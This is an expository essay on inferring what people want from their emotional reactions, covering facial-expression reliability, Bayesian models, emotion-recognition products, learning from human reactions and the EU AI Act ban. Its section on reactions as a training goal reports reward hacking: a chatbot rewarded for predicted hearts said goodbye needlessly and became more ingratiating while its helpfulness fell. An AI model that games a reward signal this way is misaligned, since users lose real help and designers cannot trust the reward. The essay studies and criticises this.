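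Constructionists predict that bodily responses vary to suit the action a person is preparing for. The pooled studies show that these responses vary a lot, but they seldom recorded what people were preparing to do, so they don't show that the variation suits the action. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that this variation is unexplained for now.

A smartwatch could therefore help a robot detect that a person has reacted strongly to something, but it would be a poor guide to whether she was delighted or furious, and so to whether she wanted more of it.

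### Estimates for a scowl and a smile

The best estimate of a scowl's reliability is that it appears in about 20 per cent of angry episodes. Children scowled in 16 per cent of the conflicts filmed at home, and 24 per cent of the one-year-olds made the angry face when someone held their arm. In the 2018 analysis, average reliability was no higher than 35 per cent for any emotion. Correcting for participants who were not really angry could raise the 20 per cent estimate, while counting only complete expressions would lower it.

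The estimate for a smile is similar but less certain. The two groups of judo winners made Duchenne smiles, which include movement around the eyes, 15 and 21 per cent of the time. The rate is probably higher when people are in company or amused, and the main analysis of happiness left out amusement. Smiles without the eye movement must be more common, but they are also easier to fake.

Nobody has a good estimate of specificity for either face in adults. Most studies don't report how often people scowl when they are not angry, or smile when they are not happy. The nearest figures come from the one-year-olds, 25 to 37 per cent of whom made the joyful face in situations meant to anger or frighten them. If none of them was enjoying the situation, the specificity of the joyful face would be 63 to 75 per cent. Adults also make Duchenne smiles on purpose, and smile to appease people or be friendly.

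Specificity greatly affects what the household robot can infer from a scowl. Suppose it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the woman at the desk is angry, and that she scowls in 22 per cent of her angry moments. If she scowls in only 5 per cent of her other moments, a scowl raises the chance that she is angry to about 33 per cent. If she scowls in 20 per cent of them, because she often reads difficult contracts, the chance rises only to about 11 per cent. The robot could measure how often she scowls when she isn't angry by watching her on days when nobody has touched her papers. It would learn little from a calm face in either case, because even with the 5 per cent rate, seeing no scowl lowers the chance that she is angry only from 10 per cent to about 8.

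## Working back from an emotional reaction to what a person wants

A robot that could always tell when the woman at the desk was angry would still not know what she was angry about. She might be angry about the robot moving her papers or about the contract in front of her. To infer her wishes from her scowl, the robot has to compare how likely she would be to scowl if she minded it moving her papers with how likely she would be to scowl if she did not.

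### The scowl in numbers

Suppose one person in five minds a robot moving their papers, so the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 that this woman does. To keep the sum short, suppose too that she is angry exactly when she minds. Write a for the chance that she scowls when she is angry, and b for the chance that she scowls when she is not. Bayes' rule then gives:

P(she minds | scowl) = 0.2a ÷ (0.2a + 0.8b)

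The table uses invented figures for three cases.

| Case | Scowls if angry (a) | Scowls if not (b) | Chance she minds, after a scowl | Chance she minds, after no scowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scowls track anger closely | 90% | 5% | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Scowls track anger loosely | 30% | 10% | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| She is reading small print | 30% | 30% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ekman's theory predicts something like the first row, at least when she has no reason to hide her anger. The second row fits Keltner and Cordaro's looser version of the theory and is closer to the rates researchers have measured. Constructionists could accept the second row as an average over many situations, but they would expect both numbers to change with what she is doing, who is in the room and what her anger is for. The small print is one thing that changes them, and it makes the scowl useless as evidence about the papers.

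Basic emotion theorists can explain the third row too, since a frown of concentration is not an expression of anger. Ekman's angry face also has raised upper eyelids and tight lips, so a robot that checked for those might bring b back down. The check would also lower a, because many angry people do not make the full expression.

People can mind something without getting angry, and they can get angry for other reasons. Suppose she gets angry on 60 per cent of the occasions when she minds and, for unrelated reasons, on 5 per cent of the occasions when she does not. The 0.82 in the first row then falls to 0.60, and the 0.43 in the second falls to 0.33. So even with a perfect theory of how faces show emotion, the robot would still need a theory of how wishes lead to anger.

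More observations help less than one might think. With the second row's figures, scowls on three separate occasions would raise the robot's estimate from 0.2 to 0.87. But a woman who minded would scowl only about three times in ten, and including the seven calm faces would lower the estimate to 0.54. Both calculations assume that the occasions are independent, which they are not if she spends the whole week on the same contract.

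The robot could do better by watching when the scowl starts. Someone who scowls at small print for 30 per cent of the morning may begin a new scowl in only 2 per cent of two-second intervals. Suppose she would begin one in 20 per cent of the intervals just after the robot moves papers she cares about. If she then starts to scowl just after the robot moves some papers, the probability that she cares about them rises from 0.2 to 0.71. To work this out, the robot needs a record of her usual facial movements and of what it did just before her expression changed, but it doesn't need a theory of anger.

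### What observers learn from a face

People make inferences of this kind without explicit calculation. In *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017) tested how well people do this when they know neither what someone wants nor what she believes. In their first story, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her colleague John often flies. She wants him either to live or to die, and she believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Volunteers learned whether John had survived, saw Grace's face as she heard the news, and rated the four combinations of belief and desire.

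The volunteers worked out what Grace wanted in all eight versions of the story, but picked the right combination of desire and belief in only two. Wu and colleagues had blended surprise into the faces whenever the news contradicted what Grace believed. They expected the volunteers to use it as a clue, but the volunteers mostly ignored it. The surprise was visible, because another group identified it when they saw the faces without the story. Perhaps people take surprise mixed with pleasure to be extra pleasure.

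When volunteers also saw how Grace looked while she waited for the news, they favoured the right combination in all eight versions. If she looked happy beforehand and unhappy afterwards, she must have expected something that did not happen. Volunteers learned about her belief from the change from pleasant to unpleasant, and about her desire from the final expression.

In the other story, Grace finds an unlabelled white powder at a chemical factory and puts some in John's coffee. In some versions she believes it is sugar, and in others poison. In four of the eight versions, her action fitted her belief and desire, and volunteers could infer both from one face. In the other four, it did not. In one of these, she thought the powder was poison and wanted John to live, but put it in his coffee anyway. After seeing one face, volunteers got her desire right in all four, but wrongly assumed she held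 the belief that would make her action sensible. Seeing a second face corrected this mistake in at most one of the four. People who act under threat or from addiction do behave like this, and observers would probably misread them too.

Wu and colleagues compared these judgements with a formula that runs the causes backwards:

P(B, D | A, O, R₀, R₁) ∝ P(R₁ | B, D, A, O) × P(R₀ | B, D, A) × P(A | B, D) × P(B, D)

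B and D are Grace's belief and desire, A is her action, O is the outcome, and R₀ and R₁ are her facial expressions before and after she learns the outcome. Other volunteers supplied the numbers on the right, for example by rating how plausible a given expression would be if Grace wanted John to live and thought he was safe. The formula's results correlated with people's inferences at 0.95 or higher in every main experiment. When the researchers removed the emotional reactions from the formula, the correlation fell below 0.15 for the plane crash and to between 0.38 and 0.53 for the factory. Removing the action lowered the correlation less. A program that learned to match features of the scene to answers, with no account of what causes what, reached about 0.58 on new cases.

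A correlation of 0.95 shows that people reason consistently from their expectations, but not that those expectations are true. Nobody in the experiments really wanted John dead. The researchers decided that a satisfied Grace should look pleased and built her face from standard posed expressions, so it always showed how she felt. This is closer to the first row of the table than to real life. The factory results held up when a professional actor who did not know the hypotheses filmed his own idea of each reaction, but an actor also tries to make each reaction clear to an audience.

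Children can make the simplest of these inferences early. Wu and colleagues describe research in which 18-month-olds, but not 14-month-olds, could tell from someone's reaction that she liked a food they disliked. Wu and Schulz (2017) found in *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* that children with an average age of five could infer a character's desires when her expression stayed pleasant or unpleasant, but did not consistently infer her beliefs. When the expression changed, the older children inferred both. It is apparently much easier to see whether someone likes a result than what she expected to happen.

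Nor do adults always combine evidence as well as the formula does. Desmond Ong and colleagues had earlier worked out how an observer should combine a face f with a situation s to judge an emotion e, and *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports the equation:

P(e | s, f) ∝ P(e | s) × P(e | f) ÷ P(e)

The division stops an observer from counting twice how common the emotion is. If anger were rare, a judgement from the situation and a judgement from the face would each already account for that. The study found that people's integration of the two is limited and varies between emotions and individuals. A machine that copied human judgements would also copy these shortcomings.

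### What the name of the emotion adds

Pleasure and displeasure were enough to show what Grace wanted because there were only two things she could have wanted. Most people want several things at once, and a more specific emotion can then help to tell those wants apart.

In the television game studied by Houlihan and colleagues, for example, a player who chooses to split the money goes home with nothing if her opponent steals it. She also goes home with nothing if they both steal. Observers expected her to feel more envy and contempt in the first case, and more guilt and regret in the second. She gets the same amount of money either way, so the difference has to come from what observers think she cares about and why they think she acted as she did.

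In the model, players care about money to varying degrees. They may also dislike ending up with less than the other player, and may separately dislike ending up with more. They also care what the audience will conclude about them, so a player might split the money because she is fair or because she wants to look fair. The model estimates these motives from her choice, then compares the result with what she wanted, what she expected, and what would have happened if she or her opponent had chosen differently. Each emotion word is a weighted mixture of these comparisons, and the model learned the weights from observers' answers. Gratitude, for example, increases when the opponent could have taken everything and chose not to.

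On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with observers, the full model scored 0.85. It scored 0.76 when it couldn't infer motives from the player's choice, and 0.66 when it used only the money. The gap was larger for predictions about specific players. The researchers gave observers a photograph and a one-line description of each of 20 players, such as a software engineer or a city councilman, and asked how that player would feel. The full model scored 0.44 at predicting how these answers differed from those for an unknown player, and the two reduced versions scored about 0.1.

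Houlihan and colleagues' model reasons from motives to emotions, but a machine could use the same weights to infer motives from emotions. Two players might each choose to split the money and lose it to an opponent who steals. If one is envious and the other only disappointed, the envious player probably has a stronger dislike of coming off worse than other people. Embarrassment would suggest that a player cares about her reputation. Choices alone don't distinguish these motives, since each could lead someone to split or to steal.

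The weights may just describe what observers expect. Observers thought the engineer would be more envious than the councilman after the same betrayal, and they had little to base this on except stereotypes about engineers and councilmen. A machine that learned values from such judgements would learn the stereotypes. People's accounts of their own emotions are better evidence. Houlihan and colleagues cite a study in which a computer used ratings of 25 appraisals to pick which of 14 emotions people had reported in 6,000 real-life events. It was right 51 per cent of the time, against about 7 per cent for random guessing. So appraisals carry a lot of information about which emotion people say they felt, but not enough to identify it reliably.

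Luo, Dastani and colleagues (2023), in *What Do You Care About*, take a stricter approach and define emotions in logic. They start from the OCC model of appraisal. In their definition, a person feels joy about an action a with respect to a value v if and only if three conditions hold:

- she believes that v is true now
- she believes that v was false before a
- v is one of the things she values

If a man is joyful after buying ice cream, an observer who knows that buying ice cream results in having some can deduce that he values having it. The definition of joy uses his belief about the result, so he could be just as joyful about buying a tub that turns out to be empty.

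An observer often knows what event caused an emotion but not which result of that event matters to the person. Luo and colleagues imagine a robot whose user is distressed after dropping a cup of coffee. She may care about the cup or about the coffee. The robot keeps both possibilities open until she drops an empty cup and is not distressed. It then concludes that she does not care about the cup, and therefore that she cares about the coffee. The robot builds an argument for each value that could explain an emotion, and a counter-argument whenever the value is at stake and the emotion fails to appear. It accepts the arguments that withstand the counter-arguments, and may revise its conclusions after the next observation.

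This is a sensible way to narrow down the possibilities, but it treats a missing reaction as proof that the person doesn't care. Suppose the robot starts with a 50 per cent probability that she cares about the cup, and that she would look distressed 30 per cent of the time if she did and 10 per cent of the time if she did not. One calm face lowers the probability only to 44 per cent. She would have to drop 12 empty cups with a calm face before it fell below 5 per cent. The system also links each emotion to only one value, so it cannot represent someone who is upset about both a favourite cup and the coffee in it. Luo and colleagues defer the question of how much a person cares about one value compared with another.

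### When the robot sees a different situation

All these methods choose from a list of possible wishes, and the list may leave out the right one. The household robot treats the stack of papers on the desk as clutter and considers only whether the woman wants it on the desk or on the shelf. But she uses the order of the papers as a filing system. When the robot lifts the stack and shuffles it, she scowls, and the robot becomes more confident that she likes papers on her desk. It puts them back in the wrong order, and she scowls again.

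Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, study a similar mistake in inferring what people want from their choices rather than their scowls. A pedestrian who does not know what a bike lane is may stand in one, and a naive observer might conclude that she wants a bicycle to hit her. In their main example, a woman prefers a small bakery's coffee to a fast-food restaurant's. The bakery is in a courtyard that can be reached only through a building she does not realize is unlocked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. A machine that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will infer that she likes fast food.

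Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning makes this assumption. Rane and colleagues instead infer the rewards R together with T̃, the person's own simplified picture of how the world works. With ζ for the path, the calculation is:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They also derive a limit on how much worse a machine can do if it ignores T̃. The limit is proportional to the difference between the two pictures of the world, and it rises steeply as future rewards count for more. If a reward loses 10 per cent of its value for each step of delay, the multiplier is 90. If it loses 1 per cent, the multiplier is 9,900. These are worst cases, but they show why a small misunderstanding can matter a lot in a long plan.

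Rane and colleagues tested the two methods in simple mazes, with openings in some of the walls that a walker might overlook. In the hardest case, the walker preferred a pink goal, but only one of the three mazes had a route to it that didn't use the openings, so she went to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard method confidently inferred that she preferred yellow. The method that also accounted for what she had noticed gave the right answer. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 answered correctly, compared with at least 98 in each of the easier cases.

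The researchers told these people that walkers always choose their favourite goal if they think they can reach it, and that some walkers might not notice the openings. The experiment therefore shows that people can take into account what someone else believes about the world, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. The researchers also gave the successful method the information that walkers might overlook the openings. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that a real street has countless features someone might miss, and that their model could not handle them.

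An emotional reaction can sometimes show that the two pictures differ. If the woman sighs as she joins the queue for fast food, or is annoyed when a friend tells her the door was open all along, she would probably have chosen differently with better information. Similarly, if the robot with the papers gets a second scowl after apparently giving her exactly what she wants, it has reason to suspect that the list of possible wishes is incomplete.

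Rane and colleagues discuss concepts of doors and bike lanes, while Barrett's theory is about emotion concepts. Ekman could accept everything Rane and colleagues say, because he also thought that people learn what counts as an insult or a danger. Barrett's theory adds that people may differ in their concepts of anger itself. Before the robot could interpret the woman's scowl, it would then have to learn both how she sees the papers and what being angry usually leads her to want.

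### Whether emotions separate wishes from mistakes

When the woman buys fast food, the sigh helps to separate what she wants from what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that nobody can make this separation from behaviour alone.

Watching the person in more situations resolves some other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this one. Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the machine has a complete record of what the person would do in every situation. Her behavior always fits the reading that she wants, at each moment, to do exactly what she does, so nothing she does counts as a mistake. A machine with no assumptions about how she plans cannot even find a safe course of action, because whatever it does, some possible set of goals would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

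Their poker example shows what emotional evidence might contribute. A woman with a full house has to decide whether to call or fold against Bob, who is betting confidently. She calls, and two opposite goals could explain why. She may want the money and expect to win because she has worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand.

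Now Bob turns over a weaker hand and the woman wins. If she wanted the money, she should be pleased, and if she wanted Bob to win, she should be dismayed. Her call didn't show which she wanted, but one glance at her face could, just as one face was enough for Wu and colleagues' volunteers when Grace's action made sense.

But the theorem applies to her smile as it did to the scowl, so the glance helps only if we assume that people look more pleased when they are pleased than when they are dismayed. Suppose instead that she wanted Bob to win and smiles when dismayed. Her smile is then just as probable as it would be if she wanted the money and smiled when pleased, so by Bayes' rule, seeing it doesn't change the relative probabilities of the two readings.

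Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that looking inside a person might help. If researchers could see the woman's brain calculating odds from the cards, it would be clear that she wanted the money. But they would first have to know which brain activity represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, and that also requires interpretation. Recognizing disappointment in a brain scan poses the same problem, because researchers have to learn what it looks like from people they already believe are disappointed.

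Emotions let a machine rely on a better assumption about people than choices do. To learn from choices, a machine needs a detailed account of when people plan badly, and Armstrong and Mindermann point out how much such an account has to contain. In anchoring, a well-known bias, people offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number than after hearing a low one. An account of this bias would have to include the size of the effect, who is most prone to it, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The assumption that people usually look and sound worse when they fail to get what they want is much shorter, and it covers poker, coffee and papers.

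In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong explores how emotions might help to tell a bias from a real preference. He imagines three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the first, buyers hear a random number. In the second, the seller insults or compliments them. In the third, the seller does this while the exchange is broadcast to the public. The prices people offer might change by the same amount each time, but most of us would call the first change a bias and the last one reasonable, with the second somewhere between. Armstrong thinks we judge them differently because the random number has nothing to do with what people care about, whereas an insult, especially a public one, stirs strong emotions that we accept as grounds for a preference.

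He therefore proposes that people first choose the emotions and stories about themselves that they consider important, and train a machine to recognize these. After that, the machine would learn from what people say about their values. An earlier *Normative assumptions* post considers regret, which seems especially useful because someone who says "I knew it was wrong when I did it" is telling us that her action conflicted with her goals. The machine could accept such statements as true, or it could look for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body.

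Armstrong admits that his proposal still relies on human judgement. Somebody has to label the emotions the machine learns from, and different people and cultures would label and weigh them differently. Regret can also be mistaken, since a gambler may regret a sensible bet because it lost. Even so, the proposal improves on learning from behaviour with no assumptions, because people can inspect the labels and argue about them.

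People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation. Basic emotion theory suggests an obvious source, since people who inherit the same emotions and expressions would start out roughly right about what one another's reactions mean. Constructionists would say that people learn most of this from those around them, which predicts more agreement within a culture than between cultures. But a child who learns what "angry" means from her father's words must already assume some things, such as that he mostly means what he says. She also knows from experience that she cries when something hurts. A machine has no such experience, so its designers have to supply the assumption.

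### How much emotion theory the models use

Wu and colleagues say their model does not require a position on whether expressions are universal or how to classify emotions. They assume only that, in a clear situation and a shared culture, people can get some emotional information from a face. Their volunteers relied mostly on valence, and got the rest from the situation and from what Grace did. A household robot could handle many everyday cases the same way. After moving the papers, it could notice that the woman looks less happy, put them back in their original order, and check whether she looks happier.

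Houlihan and colleagues need more than valence to distinguish envy from guilt, because both are unpleasant. But their model contains no inherited programs, facial expressions or brain circuits. It treats each emotion as a typical way of judging an outcome. This resembles what constructionists mean by a concept, except that Barrett's concepts also prepare the body for action. Ekman could also take the model as a description of what people think about before a slow emotion begins. Luo and colleagues' definition of joy is likewise neutral between the two theories, since it specifies when a person is joyful but not how her brain produces joy.

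These models therefore work with only valence, appraisal and context, and their success is not evidence for either theory. The theories differ on whether the same weights work for everyone. If anger is an inherited response to being thwarted or slighted, a model trained on data from Americans to infer what angry people want should work fairly well in Japan, once it is given information about what people there find insulting. If Lindquist is right that anger in Japan more often comes with a wish to repair a relationship, the model should infer the wrong wish. Researchers could test this by fitting the weights to reports of real events from one country, then using them to predict what angry people in the other country said they wanted to happen next.

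## Training machines on people's reactions

Most of the models in the previous section worked from stories, photographs and a television game. A household robot would have to learn from reactions as they happen, and engineers have tried three ways to do this. The robot can name the woman's emotion and look up a reward for it, such as −1 for anger. It can predict the reward from her face without naming any emotion. Or it can learn how she in particular reacts, and in which situations.

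### Naming the emotion first

Ekman's research was already in a form that suited computers. Campolo recounts in *Labels and Emotions* that, for a 1969 study, Ekman's team selected photographs from a pool of 3,000 posed ones and asked people to choose one of six emotion words for each. Supervised programs learn from labelled pictures like these. Ekman and Friesen later developed the Facial Action Coding System, which describes faces using 44 elementary movements. In a 1992 report on a meeting with computer scientists about automating the coding, Ekman estimated that one minute of facial movement took an hour to code by hand.

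*The Body-Algorithm-Emotion Loop* (2026), which describes an art installation about emotion recognition, explains that such software detects muscle movements, such as a raised cheek and a pulled lip corner, then outputs one of Ekman's six emotions with a confidence score. To train a robot, an engineer adds a rule that turns the label into a reward. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe an early system that used nine stickers on the person's face and assigned each type of expression a fixed reward value.

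This design borrows the most from basic emotion theory. It requires an expression to mean much the same thing on everybody's face, though it does not require emotions to be inherited. Northeastern Global News' *‘Emotion detection’ AI is a $20 billion industry* quotes Barrett's estimate that people make the expected face 20 to 30 per cent of the time. The rule that assigns the rewards is another assumption. If anger always earns −1, the robot loses a point even when the woman is angry about her contract.

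Companies sell emotion recognition for many other purposes. According to Scientific American's *Your Boss Wants to Spy on Your Inner Feelings*, the firm Zenus told Hilton Hotels that guests at one of its events found the puppies and ice cream more engaging than the open bar. Cowen's company, Hume AI, uses many more categories than Ekman's six. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* reports that the company trains its models on conversations in which experts have marked emotional cues. Marketplace (2024) reported that a legal referral company was using the models on its telephone helpline. In January 2026 Cowen and several of his engineers moved to Google DeepMind under a licensing deal, according to eWEEK's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026).

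Commercial success does not show that the categories are right. Northeastern Global News' *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (November 2026) presents Barrett's case that machine learning has not settled how to classify emotions, and that something gets lost when people sort feelings into tidy categories. One example is software that in 2005 rated the Mona Lisa 83 per cent happy, 9 per cent disgusted, 6 per cent fearful and 2 per cent angry. Like a brain-scan classifier trained on emotion labels, the software could use only the categories that people had given it, even though its figures look like measurements.

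Other researchers think successful classification does support distinct emotions. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* describes a method combining ordinary, near-infrared and thermal cameras to detect changes in blood flow and temperature as well as facial movement. Volunteers watched videos that were neutral or meant to evoke disgust, joy, fear or sexual arousal, and a computer identified the type of video 44 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. This shows that faces carry information about what people are watching. As with brain scans, a harder test would be whether the computer could recognize fear that had a quite different cause.

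*Big team science reveals promises and limitations of machine learning efforts* describes a competition in which 12 teams modelled the same recordings of 30 people, who had watched videos meant to evoke fear, boredom, relaxation or amusement. The organizers suspected that researchers might disagree about theories of emotion simply because they analyse data differently, so they varied how the teams trained and tested their programs.

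### Predicting the reward from the face

A robot can use a frown as a sign that things are going badly for someone without determining whether the frown expresses anger. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes a system built on this idea. Seventeen people each watched three rounds of a simple game in which a computer drove a bus around a grid. The bus gained 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the score, so the researchers knew which outcomes the viewers wanted. The researchers told them only that their reactions were being recorded for research, and did not ask them to teach the computer.

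Software measured the viewers' facial movements and head positions. A neural network then learned to predict, from a short stretch of video before and after each event, whether the bus had gained 6 points, lost 1 or lost 5. Its input did not include the game itself, so in principle it could also be used to interpret reactions to a different task.

To find out how much the faces revealed, the six researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched the viewers' faces alongside a disguised version of the game and ranked the three objects from best to worst. On average they put about 60 per cent of the pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best scored 78 per cent, and one did worse than chance. The network also beat chance when it ranked the objects from new recordings of the same viewers.

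Cui and colleagues then tested the network live on ten new people. The computer started with several possible rankings of the objects, updated their probabilities based on the viewer's facial expressions, and drove according to the most probable one. In nine of the ten sessions it scored better than a computer that moved at random, which is an easy standard to beat. In seven, it ended up favouring a ranking that led to the best possible driving.

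The last test used a robot arm that was supposed to put only cans in a recycling bin. Fourteen of the original viewers each watched seven attempts. The network rated how positive their faces looked, and the researchers averaged its ratings across people to rank eight different attempts. The ranking scored 0.70, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is what guessing would give. This is promising because the network had learned only from the bus game, but the averaged result doesn't show how well it could read any one person.

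This design does not depend on either theory of emotion. It requires only that the link between faces and outcomes carry over from the training sessions to ordinary use. To learn that link, researchers have to know what people want while they are reacting. Cui and colleagues knew this because they tied the viewers' pay to the outcome of the game, but the woman at the desk is not paid according to where her papers end up. The viewers also sat in a quiet room with only the game to look at, so the network rarely had to identify what they were reacting to.

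Li and colleagues gathered far more data that same year by setting up a Mario video game at a science museum in Amsterdam. They recruited 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 and kept the data from 498 of them. Each person spent up to 15 minutes training a computer player by pressing one key to reward it and another to punish it, while a camera filmed their face. The researchers then used two seconds of video around each press to train a network to predict which key the person had pressed. They tested the network only on people whose videos it had not been trained on.

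Some visitors thought that the computer was also learning from their expressions, though only the keys had any effect. Some could see on a leaderboard how their player was doing against those of their friends or family. The network's accuracy depended on these conditions:

| | No leaderboard | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Told that only the keys counted | 66% | 73% |
| Told that faces counted too | 70% | 78% |

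Random guessing would have been right about half the time. People's faces moved more when they thought their expressions mattered, and more still when they were competing. A robot trained on people who know they are teaching it may therefore interpret other people's expressions less accurately. Basic emotion theorists could say that competition made the emotions stronger, while constructionists would expect expressions to vary with what people are trying to achieve.

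Predicting feedback from faces was easier than training the computer player with those predictions. Li and colleagues reran the training sessions with the network's predictions in place of the key presses. In three of the four conditions, the computer player did only slightly better than it would have with random feedback. In the condition with 78 per cent accuracy, it scored about 10 points, compared with about 20 if every prediction had been right. The researchers also gave the network only the moments around a key press, so it did not have to find those moments itself. They did not try live training from faces, partly because someone may smile for reasons unrelated to the game.

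Even the game score is a doubtful measure of success. After a while, many visitors began teaching Mario harder things, such as collecting mushrooms, which earned no points. The scores fell, but if the visitors wanted mushrooms, a player that collected them was learning what they valued.

### Learning one person's reactions

The museum network had to interpret strangers, but a robot that lives with someone can learn that she hums when she is annoyed and goes quiet when she is pleased. Cui and colleagues expected models trained on particular people and tasks to work better than one general model, and thought this approach might also protect groups who rarely appear in the training data.

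*Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions* (2025) supports part of this. Its models could detect repeated robot errors from a person's reactions, and they still worked when the same person's interaction with the robot went differently. The paper did not test the models on new people. That is a serious gap for a general-purpose product, but less so for a household robot, which mostly needs to interpret the reactions of the few people in its home.

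This design suits constructionists best, but basic emotion theorists can accept it too, because display rules and triggers also differ between people. The difficulty is that the robot needs many reactions from each person, a record of what was happening each time, and some independent way to find out what the person wanted, such as asking. It could start with a general model and correct it as it collects more data on each person.

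### When the reaction becomes the goal

Language models now learn from reactions on a much larger scale. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a reply a heart, which they do for about one in a thousand. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model on a million conversations to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the chatbot to be helpful and safe, with no reward, a small reward or a larger reward for predicted hearts.

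In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the small reward raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent and the larger one by 28 per cent. Helpfulness scores from a separate model trained on expert judgements fell by 4 and 16 per cent respectively. The chatbot became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The word "bye" appeared in 0.7 per cent of replies from the original version and 2.8 per cent from the version with the larger reward. When one user typed gibberish several times, the chatbot wished the user well and said goodbye each time.

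People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The chatbot had learned to say goodbye without first having a pleasant conversation. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

The farewells are easy to notice but account for little of the increase. If a goodbye doubles the chance of a heart, the extra farewells would raise the overall rate by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent must have come from other changes, such as the warmer tone, and it is much harder to tell whether those served users. In one example, a user says they are having a bad day. The original chatbot offers to talk and asks what is on their mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart leaves out the question, says that tough times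 are temporary and offers a list of resources. Some users would prefer this reply, while others would rather be asked what is wrong.

It is also hard to tell what people think of the replies that get no heart. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that silence does not show dislike, and that people are more likely to respond to some kinds of reply than others. Suppose people like 80 per cent of a chatbot's answers about tax and 40 per cent of its compliments, but give a heart to one in 2,000 of the tax answers they like and one in 200 of the compliments they like. A compliment is then five times as likely as a tax answer to get a heart, though people are half as likely to like it. Wang and colleagues propose a training method that corrects for both problems, and report that it produces more accurate reward models.

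*ARF-RLHF* (2025) instead scores a chatbot's answer by classifying the user's next message as negative, neutral or positive. This makes use of far more replies than heart reactions do, and it needs only valence, so it avoids the dispute over emotion categories. But a user who thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer will still train it to give more wrong answers. *Artificial Emotion* (2025) makes a similar point about comforting replies. A model trained on people's ratings learns which phrases they rate highly, but not whether the comfort helped.

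All these systems rely on a link between people's reactions and their interests that held when researchers collected the data. Training then changes the conditions that produced the link. Suppose the woman at the desk smiles 20 per cent of the time when the robot tidies her papers and 60 per cent of the time when it tells a joke. A robot rewarded for smiles will tell jokes and leave her papers in a mess.

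A robot that uses smiles as evidence has no such incentive. Its model predicts that she would laugh at the joke whether or not she cared about her papers, so her laughter doesn't change its estimate of how much she cares about them. Cui and colleagues' bus worked this way in the live test. It used people's faces to choose between possible goals, all of which concerned passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so amusing people would not have advanced any of them. But this protection depends on the list of possible goals, and a robot in a home would need a far longer list.

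Neither theory of emotion prevents the problem. A basic emotion theorist might suggest rewarding only Duchenne smiles. That would reduce the reward for polite smiles, but a chatbot could still be rewarded for telling good jokes. Even a perfect emotion detector would not be enough. If a chatbot wrongly tells a frightened patient that a lump is harmless, her relief is genuine even though the chatbot has failed her. Han and colleagues found that their model for predicting heart reactions was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones.

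Constructionists would have the machine pay attention to context, which makes it better at working out what a smile means. But if the machine is rewarded for smiles, a detailed model of what makes a particular woman smile also makes it better at getting her to smile. Fitting the model to one person could therefore make the problem worse.

The designer's choice of goal matters more here than the theory. Hume AI has advertised its voice assistant with the words "Optimize for happiness" in *Emotional intelligence for any application*. According to its launch announcement, quoted in *I'm hopeful but wary of "empathic" AI*, the company trained the assistant "to optimize for positive expressions like happiness and satisfaction". A caller who hangs up content may have got what she needed, or she may only have enjoyed the conversation. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply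 also scores well for helpfulness, which would discourage needless goodbyes. Asking people a week later whether the advice had worked would be a slower but better check on whether the chatbot had served them.

People can also learn to produce the reactions that make a machine do what they want. According to Northeastern Global News, a Canon subsidiary fitted its Beijing office in 2020 with doors that opened when someone smiled. Employees will smile to get in whether or not they are happy, so their smiles at the door provide very little evidence of morale. Cui and colleagues warn that people who know a robot is adapting to their facial expressions could manipulate it in the same way, which might be dangerous in places such as hospital corridors.

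### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble gives scientific reasons for the ban. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them in the same way. It also cites the technology's limited reliability, lack of specificity and poor generalizability. Barrett and colleagues had criticized research on facial expressions in much the same terms in 2019.

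The scientific objections also apply to shops and cars, where the Act generally permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. The ban is limited to workplaces and schools because of the preamble's other argument, which is that employers and schools have power over the people they monitor, so a wrong reading can do more harm and is harder to refuse. Perfect accuracy would remove the scientific objections, but employers and schools would still have that power.

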